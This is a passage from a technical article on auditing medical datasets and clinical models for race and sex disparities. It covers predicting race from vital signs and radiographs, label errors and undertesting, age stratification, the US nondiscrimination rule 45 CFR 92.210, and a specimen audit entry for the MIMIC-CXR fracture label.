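The last column applies to any model that receives only these inputs, whatever it predicts. The auditor could guess that flagged patients belong to group A and everyone else to group B. If the model's flag rate is higher in group A than in group B by G, these guesses are right for a share (1 + G) / 2 of the patients. They cannot be right more often than the best possible classifier, so G can be at most twice that classifier's accuracy, minus 1. A filter that tests each measurement separately would give a limit of 4 percentage points, but the true limit is 38.

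Real inputs are correlated, which can weaken or strengthen the effect. If every pair of measurements has a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the variance of the total is 10.9 times as large and the AUC falls to 0.58. But if half of the measurements are higher in group A and the other half are higher in group B, the same correlation raises the AUC slightly, to 0.77, because a classifier can subtract one half from the other and cancel some of the variation they share.

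Two or more inputs together can identify a patient's group even if no single input differs between groups. For example, two yes-or-no inputs might each be "yes" for half of the patients in each group, but always match in one group and never match in the other. Testing each input separately against group gives a chi-square statistic of zero, but the two inputs together identify every patient's group.

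### Predicting the group from all the inputs

An auditor can test all the inputs together by training a classifier to predict recorded race or sex from them. The auditor first divides the patients at random into a training set and a test set, keeping all of each patient's records in the same set. The auditor then trains the classifier on the training set, calculates its AUC on the test set, and resamples the test patients to get a confidence interval for the AUC.

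The classifier must be tested on patients who were not in its training data. With 100 continuous inputs, a linear classifier can perfectly separate almost any 101 patients into two groups, even if the inputs are pure noise.

The AUC is a better summary than the percentage of correct predictions when the groups differ in size. If 90% of the patients are White, a classifier that always predicts "White" is right 90% of the time but has an AUC of 0.5.

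If the inputs contained no information about the group, the AUC would average 0.5, with a standard error of

√( (n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁n₂) )

for n₁ and n₂ test patients. With 100,000 test patients in each group, an AUC of 0.503 would be statistically significant, so the auditor should compare the confidence interval for the AUC with a margin instead of relying on a p-value.

A high AUC is stronger evidence than a low one, because a better classifier might find information that the first one missed. In the example of 100 measurements, a simple classifier trained on 100 patients per group would reach an AUC of only about 0.66, while training on 1,000 per group would raise it to about 0.74. An auditor should therefore try several kinds of classifier, including one that can detect combinations of inputs, before concluding that the inputs reveal little about race or sex.

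### Race and ethnicity in vital signs

In *Bias in vital signs?* (2025), Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues tried to predict patients' recorded race or ethnicity from heart rate, respiratory rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. They used eICU, a public database of about 200,000 intensive care admissions to 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. After exclusions, their sample had 9,215 White, 1,066 Black and 482 Hispanic patients.

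They compared two groups at a time, matching patients on age, gender, admission diagnosis and an illness severity score. The inputs were summaries of the first 24 hours, such as the average, minimum, maximum and variance of each vital sign. They trained three kinds of classifier and tested them by five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the patients serves once as the test set. The table shows the results for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, after they had tuned its settings.

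| Groups | Patients per group | AUC | Standard deviation across the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White | 844 | 0.74 | 0.030 |
| Hispanic and White | 392 | 0.67 | 0.072 |
| Hispanic and Black | 222 | 0.74 | 0.030 |

The standard deviations are not confidence intervals. A standard approximation, which treats each pair of groups as a single test set, gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.72 to 0.76, 0.63 to 0.71 and 0.69 to 0.79, all well above 0.5.

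The classifier assigned about two in three patients to the right group, even though Velichkovska and colleagues describe the differences in individual vital signs as very small. The differences were significant for heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation measured by pulse oximeter, a device that shines light through the skin. Among the matched Black and White patients, typical heart rates were 87 and 84 beats per minute, and typical oximeter readings were 99% and 98%. A model that flagged every patient whom this classifier labelled Black would flag about two-thirds of the Black patients and one-third of the White patients.

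The researchers repeated the Black and White comparison with different inputs to find which ones contained the information. The oxygen and blood pressure rows below also include heart and respiratory rates.

| Inputs | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, tuned XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| All vital signs | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Oxygen from a pulse oximeter | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Oxygen from an arterial line | 0.59 | 0.60 |
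| Blood pressure from an arm cuff | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Blood pressure from an arterial line | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Arterial line measurements only | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| How often staff took measurements | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Much of the information about race came from the pulse oximeter, whose readings are known to vary with skin colour. Much less came from an arterial line, which measures inside a blood vessel. The researchers conclude that the frequency of measurement does not significantly influence the prediction, but with 844 patients per group, an AUC of 0.57 is about five standard errors above 0.5, so the frequency does contain a little information about race.

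Logistic regression did worse with all the vital signs (0.61) than with the oximeter set (0.73). It could have given the extra inputs zero weight, so the drop probably reflects how the researchers fitted the model rather than a lack of information. An auditor who had tried only logistic regression on the full set would have greatly underestimated how much information the set contains.

The matching was imperfect, since the Black patients were typically 59 years old and the White patients 63. Age does not seem to explain the result, because the AUC was 0.78 in a smaller cohort matched on exact age. However, the researchers did not match patients by hospital. If Black and White patients tended to go to different hospitals, the classifier may partly have detected differences in local equipment or practice. A model trained on the same data could still use the pattern, whatever its cause.

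### Race in chest radiographs

In 2022 Judy Gichoya, who also worked on the vital signs study, and her colleagues showed that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest radiographs and other scans with high accuracy, although radiologists could not. The information was spread throughout the image. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) report in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* that later researchers predicted race from the number of pixels at each brightness level, without using the pixels' positions.

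A chi-square test for each pixel could not have found this, because the same pixel can show different parts of the body in different images. A joint classifier avoids the problem by learning its own features, which are the numbers a network calculates from an image before its last layer turns them into a prediction.

Gichoya and her colleagues also tested whether networks trained only to detect disease had learned about race. They froze such a network, replaced its last layer and trained the new layer to predict race from the network's features. The new layer could predict race, and they concluded that disease models were likely to pick up racial cues and use them in their decisions.

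In March 2026, Sutariya and Petersen used the same technique to test whether altering the images first would reduce the racial information in a disease model's features. They trained the model on one frontal radiograph per patient from MIMIC-CXR (Boston) and also tested it on 51,627 radiographs from CheXpert (Stanford). One method blacked out everything outside the lungs (masking), another cut the image to a rectangle around the lungs (cropping), and a third adjusted the contrast in small areas.

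| Method | Race AUC, Boston | Race AUC, Stanford | Disease AUC, Stanford | Racial gap in disease AUC, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

The researchers recommend cropping because it reduced the race AUC at Stanford while hardly affecting disease detection. But cropping made no difference in Boston, where the layer that predicted race had been trained. The lower AUC at Stanford could mean that the features contained less racial information, or that the Boston-trained layer transferred less well to cropped images from another hospital. Training a new race layer on Stanford images would help distinguish these explanations.

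The last column also gives a reason not to treat the race AUC as a measure of unfairness. Masking lowered the race AUC the most but did not change the racial gap in disease detection. The gap was slightly smaller with adjusted contrast, even though the race AUC stayed the same. The study gives no confidence intervals for these gaps, so the small differences between them may be due to chance.

### Information, use and harm

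An auditor who can predict race from a model's inputs has shown that the inputs contain information about race. Showing that the model uses that information requires separate evidence, as does showing that the use harms anyone.

If race is itself an input, the auditor can test directly whether the model uses it by changing only the recorded race and checking whether the output changes. This is not possible with a radiograph, because nobody knows which changes to the image would alter only the racial information. Gichoya tested the features to try to get around this difficulty.

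Glocker and colleagues showed why that test is not enough by applying it to networks that could not have learned racial cues from radiographs. One had been trained only on everyday photographs, and another had random, untrained weights. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing each racial group from the other two in CheXpert.

| What the network learned before the race test | White | Asian | Black |
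|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Objects in everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Features from the network trained on photographs predicted race about as well as the disease model's features, even though that network was never trained on radiographs. The disease model's result is therefore not evidence that disease training caused it to encode race.

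A model's features can reveal race even if race doesn't affect its diagnosis. For example, a network might produce two features, a and b, and use a + b as its disease score. In one racial group, a is typically one unit higher and b one unit lower than in the other. A new layer can predict the group from a − b, but the two shifts cancel in a + b, so the average disease score is the same in both groups. The model would in effect use race only if the combination of features that separates sick from healthy patients also separated the groups.

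Glocker and colleagues therefore looked for that overlap. They resampled the test images to correct for age and disease prevalence, as they had when comparing error rates. They then identified the main directions in which the features varied and checked whether those that separated images by disease also separated them by race or sex. They also trained a second network to predict disease, race and sex together. In this network, the features for race and disease mostly varied in different directions, whereas they should line up if race helped with diagnosis. The second network detected disease about as well as the first.

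The researchers found no strong evidence that the disease models used race, but they did not rule it out. In CheXpert, the models remained worse at detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients after resampling, and the scores for that condition were shifted in this group. The shift could come from the models using racial information or from other causes, such as label errors.

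In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) later found stronger signs of overlap in a different model. This was a foundation model, a general-purpose network on which developers can build many diagnostic tools, and it was trained on more than 800,000 chest radiographs. In the three directions most closely related to disease, 10 of 12 comparisons between racial groups or between the sexes were significant, compared with 4 of 12 for an ordinary disease model.

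The number of significant tests is a crude measure, since with 1,000 patients per racial group, a shift of less than about 0.15 standard deviations would often go undetected. But the disease detectors built on the foundation model also performed less evenly across groups. Their true positive rate minus their false positive rate was 10.7% to 11.6% below the average of all groups for pleural effusion in Black patients, and 6.8% to 7.8% below it for "No Finding" in women. Together, these results make it more plausible that the features cause the detectors to treat the groups differently, but they do not prove it, because the researchers did not remove the group information and check whether the gaps closed.

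Evidence of harm has to come from differences in the model's errors between groups and the effects of those errors on patients. Using group information can also make a model more accurate. For example, healthy women tend to have lower haemoglobin levels than healthy men, so a model that takes sex into account may interpret a low reading more accurately. A model can also be unfair even if its inputs reveal nothing about the group. If 5% of one group and 15% of another have a disease, and the model flags 10% of each, it must miss at least a third of the cases in the second group.

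### The US rule on decision support tools

US regulations already require many healthcare organisations to look for race and sex among the inputs of their tools. The rule, known as 45 CFR 92.210, implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal funds. It covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, whether or not the tool uses AI. Its text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, has three parts:

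- An organisation must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of such tools.
- It has an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with "input variables or factors that measure" any of these characteristics.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The rule does not require a chi-square test, a joint classifier or any other statistical method. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, suggests asking vendors which inputs their tools use and testing whether a tool's output varies with its measurement of race or sex. What counts as reasonable depends partly on an organisation's size and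 resources, so the office would expect more from a large hospital than from a small practice.

The letter's clearest example is an older kidney function equation that gives different results depending on whether staff select "Black" or "non-Black". The equation has led to fewer referrals to kidney specialists, and hospitals can replace it with a version that does not use race.

It is less clear whether the duty to identify tools covers inputs that reveal race without recording it, such as vital signs or radiographs. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) noted that the rule does not directly address implicit bias. Yet the HHS Office for Civil Rights gives the pulse oximeter, which has no input for race, as an example of a tool that may require action because it can overestimate oxygen levels in patients of colour. The general ban on discrimination applies whatever inputs a tool uses.

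The ban took effect in July 2024 and the two duties in May 2025. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation that concerned gender identity, but not Section 92.210. The other provisions remained in force, according to a June notice in the Federal Register (2026). Section 92.210 was still in the federal code in mid-July 2026 and is probably still in force in December.

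It is unclear how strictly HHS will enforce section 92.210. Before the two duties took effect, the American College of Radiology warned that the department's intentions had become less clear. In July 2026, HHS removed disparate-impact liability, which can apply without any intent to discriminate, from its regulations under Title VI, an older civil rights law covering race, colour and national origin. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change is limited to Title VI, so it did not repeal section 92.210. But the change suggests that the department may be reluctant to act on an unintended racial disparity alone. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional.

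## Testing whether the labels depend on race or sex

An auditor can also cross-tabulate a model's labels with race or sex. If the chi-square test rejects independence, the disease may be more common in one group, staff may test or diagnose one group more readily, or the hospital may record the same diagnosis less reliably for one group. The contingency table does not separate these effects.

### How label errors create and hide disparities

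The sensitivity of a label is the share of patients with the disease whose records carry the label. Its specificity is the share of patients without the disease whose records do not carry it. Within each group,

labelled prevalence = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence).

The first term is the share of patients who have both the disease and the label, and the second is the share who have the label but not the disease. The table shows three invented examples, with group A's value listed first.

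| Example | True prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Labelled prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal disease, unequal detection | 10%, 10% | 0.9, 0.7 | 1, 1 | 9%, 7% |
| Unequal disease, equal labels | 7%, 9% | 0.9, 0.7 | 1, 1 | 6.3%, 6.3% |
| Equal disease, unequal false positives | 1%, 1% | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.999, 0.99 | 0.9%, 1.8% |

In the first example, 100,000 records split equally between the groups would give a chi-square statistic of about 136, although the disease is equally common in both. In the second, group B has more disease but staff miss more of it, so the labelled prevalences match and adding records would not reveal the difference in disease. False positives matter most for rare conditions, because almost everyone lacks the condition and could be wrongly labelled as having it. In the third example, a fall in specificity of less than one percentage point doubles the labelled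 prevalence.

If both groups have the same sensitivity and specificity, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

labelled difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference.

If the labels have the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, labelling errors shrink a difference in prevalence but cannot create one. For example, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, true prevalences of 8% and 4% become labelled prevalences of 11% and 8%. The difference falls from 4 percentage points to 3, and the ratio from 2 to about 1.4.

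An auditor who knew the error rates in each group could solve the first equation for the true prevalence:

true prevalence = (labelled prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

But a table of two groups gives only two labelled prevalences, and the two equations have six unknowns. Published error rates are an uncertain substitute. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, a systematic review, found that diagnosis codes were moderately to highly accurate at identifying patients with a condition and better at identifying those without it, but sensitivity varied widely between studies. Errors in recorded race add to the uncertainty. In *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, replacing hospitals' race data with the Census Bureau's changed one group's prevalence of rhinitis by 4.8 percentage points.

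An auditor can calculate how large the label errors would have to be to explain a disparity. The fracture label in MIMIC-CXR is 2.68 times as common on White patients' images as on Black patients' images. If fractures were equally common in both groups' images and there were no false positives, the label's sensitivity for Black patients would have to be only 37% of its sensitivity for White patients, for example 30% against 80%. A radiologist who reread a modest sample of images would probably notice a gap that wide. The disparity could also come from doctors' decisions about whom to X-ray.

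### Unequal testing

Many clinical labels depend on a test that a doctor has to order. Developers often label untested patients as not having the disease. If the test is accurate, the label's sensitivity is then the share of patients with the disease whom doctors tested. The first example in the table shows what happens when doctors test 90% of patients with the disease in one group and 70% in another.

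Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) distinguish two patterns in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*. Disparate censorship means that doctors test one group more often than another, and undertesting means that they test one group less often than another at the same level of risk. A healthier group may need fewer tests, so only undertesting suggests that doctors are missing more disease in one group than in another at the same level of risk.

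Chang and colleagues compared testing rates for 337,630 hospital admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients in MIMIC-IV. Black patients were significantly less likely to have several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest radiographs. In a sample this large, a gap of about 0.6 percentage points would have been significant for a test that half of patients receive, even after the study's correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that the lower rates do not prove undertesting, since the comparison did not account for how ill the patients were.

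To measure undertesting directly, researchers need a test that everyone received, whether or not a doctor thought it necessary. UK Biobank took blood from all its volunteers when they enrolled between 2006 and 2010. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the blood test results of 186,449 participants with their medical records. The records had no matching diagnosis for 19% of participants whose results were in the range for diabetes, 32% of those in the range for chronic kidney disease and 62% of those in the range for anaemia.

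The anaemia label was more sensitive in non-white participants than in white participants, whereas auditors usually worry about the reverse. Among participants with haemoglobin in the anaemic range, 57% of non-white participants already had a record of anaemia, compared with 36% of white participants. If 5% of each group were truly anaemic and there were no false positives, the recorded prevalences would be about 2.9% and 1.8%, and an auditor would conclude that anaemia was 1.6 times as common in non-white people.

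Among participants with no record of anaemia at enrolment, doctors recorded it within five years 14 percentage points more often in non-white participants than in white ones. Milder anaemia in white participants does not seem to explain the gap, since adjusting for severity hardly changed the association. Excluding inherited haemoglobin disorders, which are more common in non-white people, reduced the gap only to 11 points. Recording of kidney disease, however, did not differ significantly by ethnicity, and diabetes was recorded more slowly in non-white participants after adjustment for other characteristics. An auditor therefore cannot assume that records always understate disease in minority groups, or apply the same correction to every label.

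These figures may exaggerate how much disease doctors missed. A single abnormal result is not a diagnosis, and a doctor may reasonably decide that a borderline value needs no action. Of 452 participants with unrecorded anaemia who had a second test a few years later, only 26% were still in the anaemic range.

### Cost as a label

A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its label was each patient's medical costs in the following year, a proxy for how much care the patient needed.

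The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median risk score, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score because less was spent on their care than on White patients' care at the same level of illness.

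Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. Comparing only the groups' averages for the label, annual cost, would have been misleading. Black patients' average was higher, at $8,442 against $7,540, so an auditor might have expected the algorithm to favour them, but they were also considerably sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2.

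Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The second label depends on doctors' diagnoses, so it could still undercount illness in patients with poor access to care. However, Black patients also had worse laboratory results and blood pressure readings than White patients with the same score.

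*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* revisited the choice of label using a measure of how easily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the racial difference on this measure was 0.47 when the label was total cost, but was not significant when the label was chronic conditions (95% interval −0.04 to 0.16). Among lower-risk patients, significant differences remained with every label.

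### Comparing patients of similar age

A label can also be more common in one group than another because the groups differ in age. In MIMIC-CXR, the "No Finding" label becomes much less common as patients get older. The table applies Zhang and colleagues' figures for each age band to two invented groups, A and B, in which the label is equally common at any given age.

| Age | "No Finding" | Share of group A | Share of group B |
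|---|---|---|---|
| 18–40 | 63.41% | 10% | 20% |
| 40–60 | 45.51% | 30% | 38% |
| 60–80 | 31.91% | 43% | 33% |
| Over 80 | 22.86% | 17% | 9% |
| All ages | | 37.6% | 42.6% |

The last row gives each group's overall prevalence, the average of its four age-specific prevalences weighted by its age mix. The label is 5.0 percentage points more common in group B only because group B is younger. If A and B had as many images as White and Black patients have in MIMIC-CXR, the chi-square statistic would be about 485.

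The actual gap between Black and White patients is 9.69 points. The published figures do not break down age by race, so they cannot show how much of the gap comes from age. Age probably contributes, because Black patients in the same hospital's emergency department had a median age of 46, compared with 55 for White patients.

Stratification means dividing the patients into bands, or strata, and comparing the groups within each one. In the example, the difference is zero in all four strata. An auditor can combine the strata into a single figure in two main ways.

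Direct standardisation applies each group's age-specific prevalences to the same age mix:

standardised prevalence = Σ (share of the standard population in a stratum) × (the group's prevalence in that stratum).

With the age mix of MIMIC-CXR as a whole as the standard, both invented groups have a standardised prevalence of 39.7%.

The Mantel–Haenszel method instead gives more weight to strata that contain more information. In stratum i, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the numbers of one group's records with and without the label, cᵢ and dᵢ the same numbers for the other group, and nᵢ the total. The combined odds ratio is

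Σ (aᵢdᵢ / nᵢ) / Σ (bᵢcᵢ / nᵢ).

In the example, the odds ratio between B and A falls from 1.23 without stratification to 1.00 with it. The auditor combines prevalence differences by weighting each stratum's difference by the product of the two group sizes divided by their sum. This method works better than standardisation when some strata are small, but its result doesn't describe any particular population. The accompanying significance test is as sensitive to sample size as the ordinary chi-square test.

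Both methods can hide a disparity that changes direction with age. Suppose the label is 5 points more common in group B among patients under 60, and 5 points less common among older patients. If the groups are the same size, the Mantel–Haenszel difference is about −0.1 points. Standardising to group A's age mix gives −1.0 points, and standardising to group B's gives +0.8. None of these averages shows the 5-point gaps, so the auditor should look at each stratum first. Wide age bands can also make the adjustment for age incomplete, because one group may still be older within the 60–80 band.

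### When adjustment hides the disparity

Age is usually a confounder in these comparisons because it affects the label, differs between the groups and does not result from how the hospital treats them. Adjusting for a variable that does result from that treatment can remove part of the disparity the auditor is looking for.

Suppose two groups arrive at an emergency department equally ill, but nurses give an urgent triage score to 50% of one group and only 30% of the other. Doctors then test 80% of urgent patients and 40% of the rest, whatever their group. The overall testing rates are 60% and 52%, but within each triage level the two groups are tested at the same rate. Adjusting for triage therefore removes the 8-point gap, even though the nurses' scoring caused all of it.

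Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, which followed up the earlier work on unequal testing. They matched emergency visits by Black and White patients on age, sex, main complaint and triage score. The table shows the results for the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV data, with differences given as White minus Black.

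| Outcome | Before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| Blood count | 9.1 points | 1.7 points |
| Admission to hospital | 15.0 points | 2.7 points |
| Troponin test, for heart damage | White patients tested more often | −2.1 points |

After matching, most of the gap in blood counts disappeared, and the gap in troponin tests changed direction. A heart attack label could therefore miss more cases among White patients than among Black patients with similar complaints, the opposite of what the unmatched rates suggest. Results at a second hospital, in Michigan, were similar.

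Because nurses might score Black and White patients differently for the same problem, the researchers repeated the analysis without triage scores and found similar results. This makes it less likely that adjusting for triage hid a large disparity. However, the matched sample included only 51% of Black patients' visits and 19% of White patients' visits in Boston, and the differences may not apply to unmatched patients.

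The remaining gaps in testing are small but could affect a label. Doctors ordered blood cultures at 10.3% of matched visits by White patients and 9.5% of those by Black patients. If the same relative gap existed among patients with a bloodstream infection, and infections were equally common in both groups, the label would be about 8% more common in White patients solely because they were tested more often.

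The same question about adjustment applies to psychiatric diagnoses. *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* (Valentine, Lepow and colleagues, 2025) cites US studies in which doctors diagnosed schizophrenia two to four times as often in Black patients as in White patients. One explanation is that doctors mistake depression or the effects of trauma for schizophrenia more often in Black patients, which would mean the label has lower specificity for them.

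The researchers used a language model to measure the share of negative sentences in emergency psychiatric notes for 29,005 patients with schizophrenia or another psychiatric diagnosis. Patients with more negative notes were more likely to have a schizophrenia diagnosis, and adjusting for this measure weakened the association between race and diagnosis. If negative language reflects doctors' bias, the adjustment removes from the estimate one of the ways the disparity arises, so the weaker association does not mean that the disparity is smaller. But severe psychosis can also lead a doctor to write that a patient has poor insight or judgement, so the measure may partly reflect the illness.

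### Rereading the reports

Programs extracted the MIMIC-CXR labels from radiology reports, so a person can check the labels by reading the same reports. Zhang and colleagues selected 1,200 reports that one of these programs had labelled "No Finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and three racial or ethnic groups. A radiologist read the reports without seeing the images and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. Agreement did not differ significantly by sex, ethnicity or the combination of the two. It did differ by age, and was highest for patients aged 18 to 40 and lowest for those over 80.

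The study was too small to rule out moderate differences between groups. The table gives the difference each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting, alongside the raw comparison of "No Finding" between White and Black patients in the full dataset. The last row treats images as independent, so its true value is somewhat higher.

| Comparison | Size | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, two ethnic groups | 400 reports each | 9.5 points |
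| Agreement, men and women | 600 reports each | 7.8 points |
| Agreement, two combinations of sex and ethnicity | 200 reports each | 13.4 points |
| Raw prevalence, White and Black patients | 287,000 images in total | 0.6 points |

The raw comparison can detect a difference about 15 times smaller, but it cannot distinguish differences in health from differences in labelling. Detecting a 2-point difference in agreement would take about 9,000 reports per group. At a minute per report, a radiologist would need 300 hours to read them for two groups.

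The study would have missed a 6-point difference in agreement between White and Black patients more often than not, and a difference of that size could substantially change the racial gap. If the labels are correct 64.1% of the time in both groups, 22.2% of White patients' images and 28.4% of Black patients' images have a correct "No Finding" label, a gap of 6.2 points. If agreement were 67.1% for White patients and 61.1% for Black patients, the gap would be 3.8 points. If those two rates were swapped, it would be 8.6 points.

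Agreement is also different from sensitivity and specificity, because the radiologist read only reports that already had the label. In *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, two radiologists checked 1,000 randomly selected reports, including those without each label. The labelling software found 99.3% of the normal reports, but only 70.0% of its "No Finding" labels were correct. For fracture, it found only 73.9% of the cases mentioned in the reports, but all its positive labels were correct, so rereading only the reports labelled "fracture" would have found no errors.

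Agreement can be similar for two groups whose error rates differ, because it also depends on how many radiographs are truly normal. Suppose the program in Boston also finds 99.3% of normal reports, and agreement is exactly 64.1% for both White and Black patients. The program would have to put "No Finding" on 16% of White patients' abnormal images and 22% of Black patients' to produce the labelled prevalences in MIMIC-CXR. If these error rates had been equal, agreement would have been about 67% for Black patients and 51% for White patients, and the study would almost certainly have detected that gap.

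This calculation uses a figure from Brazil and applies results for reports to images, so it only justifies checking the program's errors on abnormal reports. The difference need not come from race itself, since younger patients may have milder abnormalities that are easier for a program to miss. The same arithmetic helps explain the result for age. Few patients over 80 have normal radiographs, so a larger share of their "No Finding" labels would be wrong even if the program read every age group's reports equally well.

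Rereading the text also cannot reveal abnormalities that the original radiologist missed. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) compared eight radiologists' readings for 500 CheXpert patients. Disagreement was similar across demographic groups, and the researchers concluded that label errors were probably not a major source of bias. But comparing the radiologists' readings cannot reveal mistakes they all made. If the sample had the same share of Black patients as CheXpert overall, it included only about 27, too few for a precise comparison.

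### How label errors reach a model

A model does not always reproduce the errors in its labels. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers changed 25% of one group's positive labels to negative, trained image classifiers on the altered data and tested them against the correct labels. When the groups were hard to tell apart from the images, the models mostly overcame the errors, because they could learn what the disease looked like from the other group. The easier the groups were to tell apart, the more accuracy fell for the group with the faulty labels. Information about race or sex in the inputs can therefore do harm by letting a model learn a separate, less accurate rule for one group.

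In 2022 simulations by Chang and colleagues, the effect depended on which group doctors undertested. The difference in AUC between groups grew when doctors undertested the higher-risk group. It stayed at or below 0.01 when they undertested the lower-risk group, even when most of that group's cases went undetected. But a model with a high AUC can still underestimate the risk of everyone in a group.

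Testing a model against the same faulty labels it was trained on can hide the errors they cause. Jeong and colleagues trained some models on recorded diagnoses and others on blood results, then used them to choose which people without a diagnosis to test. The models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with results in the disease range. For anaemia, the model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people who were anaemic at enrolment, so a developer who chose a model by how well it predicted diagnoses would have picked that one.

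Researchers may be able to recover some of the missing information from records of who was tested and how advanced the disease was at diagnosis. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for diseases that get steadily worse. If doctors test one group less often, its patients tend to have more advanced disease when they are diagnosed. The method uses this pattern to estimate how many more patients would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested both groups at the same rate, and then trains a model on the corrected labels.

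In simulations, an uncorrected model underestimated risk in the undertested group, where there were 1.34 times as many cases as it predicted. The correction reduced this ratio to 1.02. The researchers also applied the method to kidney disease, using UK health records of patients whose doctors tested those with diabetes far more often than others. For patients without diabetes, the ratio fell from 1.55 to 1.01. The simulations are the better test of accuracy, because nobody knows how many cases are missing from the real records.

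The method assumes that the disease progresses equally fast in both groups. If it progresses faster in one, patients in that group will also have more advanced disease at diagnosis, and the method could wrongly attribute this to a delay in testing. When Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues simulated such a difference, some of the method's estimates were wrong, but its predictions were still closer to the truth than the uncorrected model's.

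## What an audit report should state

A reader of an audit needs to know what the auditor compared, how large the gap is and whether anyone should act on it. The template below gives this information in the order the reader needs it, with a separate entry for each comparison of two groups on one label.

1. State the question and the decision that depends on the answer. "Does the label depend on race?" is too vague, because in a large dataset the answer is nearly always yes.
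2. Name the unit counted, such as images, emergency visits or patients, and say whether the dataset identifies patients. Goodin, Delcher and colleagues (2017), in *The Power and Pitfalls of Big Data Research in Obstetrics and Gynecology*, warn that the National Inpatient Sample, a widely used US database of hospitalisations, has no patient identifier and may count some people twice. An auditor cannot correct for repeated records in such a database and should say so.
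3. Give the size of each group, the number of records with unknown race or sex, and the number with a missing or uncertain label. Explain who recorded race or sex, and how.
4. Give each group's conditional prevalence, the counts behind it and an interval that allows for repeated records.
5. Give the prevalence difference and the prevalence ratio, with intervals, and say which group comes first.
6. State the margin, the reason for it and the date on which the auditor chose it.
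7. Give the results within strata, such as age bands, and explain the choice of strata.
8. Give the p-value last, or leave it out.

### A specimen entry

This entry applies the template to the fracture label in MIMIC-CXR, using the percentages that Zhang and colleagues published. The decision, the margin and the reason for that margin are hypothetical.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question and decision | Is the fracture label as common on Black patients' images as on White patients' images? If not, radiologists will reread a sample before the hospital trains a model on the labels. |
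| Unit | Images, about 5.8 per patient. The 95% intervals assume a design effect of 3.4. |
| Groups and missing values | White: 228,200 images. Black: 58,700. Other or unknown race: 89,300 (23.7%). Uncertain fractures count as absent. |
| Conditional prevalence | White: 1.98% (1.87 to 2.09), about 4,520 images. Black: 0.74% (0.61 to 0.87), about 435 images. |
| Difference and ratio, White compared with Black | 1.24 points (1.07 to 1.41). Ratio 2.68 (2.2 to 3.2). |
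| Margin | 0.5 points, or a ratio of 1.25. Clinicians would not delay training for a smaller gap. Both intervals lie above the margin. |
| Strata | Age, sex and reason for the examination: not yet analysed. |
| p-value | Below 0.001 (χ² = 125 after dividing by the design effect). |

The auditor could interpret the entry in one sentence:

> The fracture label appears on about 12 more images per 1,000 among White patients than among Black patients, a difference larger than the margin. These counts do not show whether the groups differ in how often they have fractures, how often they get X-rays or how accurately the label records fractures.

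Writing "White patients have more fractures" or "the hospital misses fractures in Black patients" would mean choosing one explanation without evidence for it.

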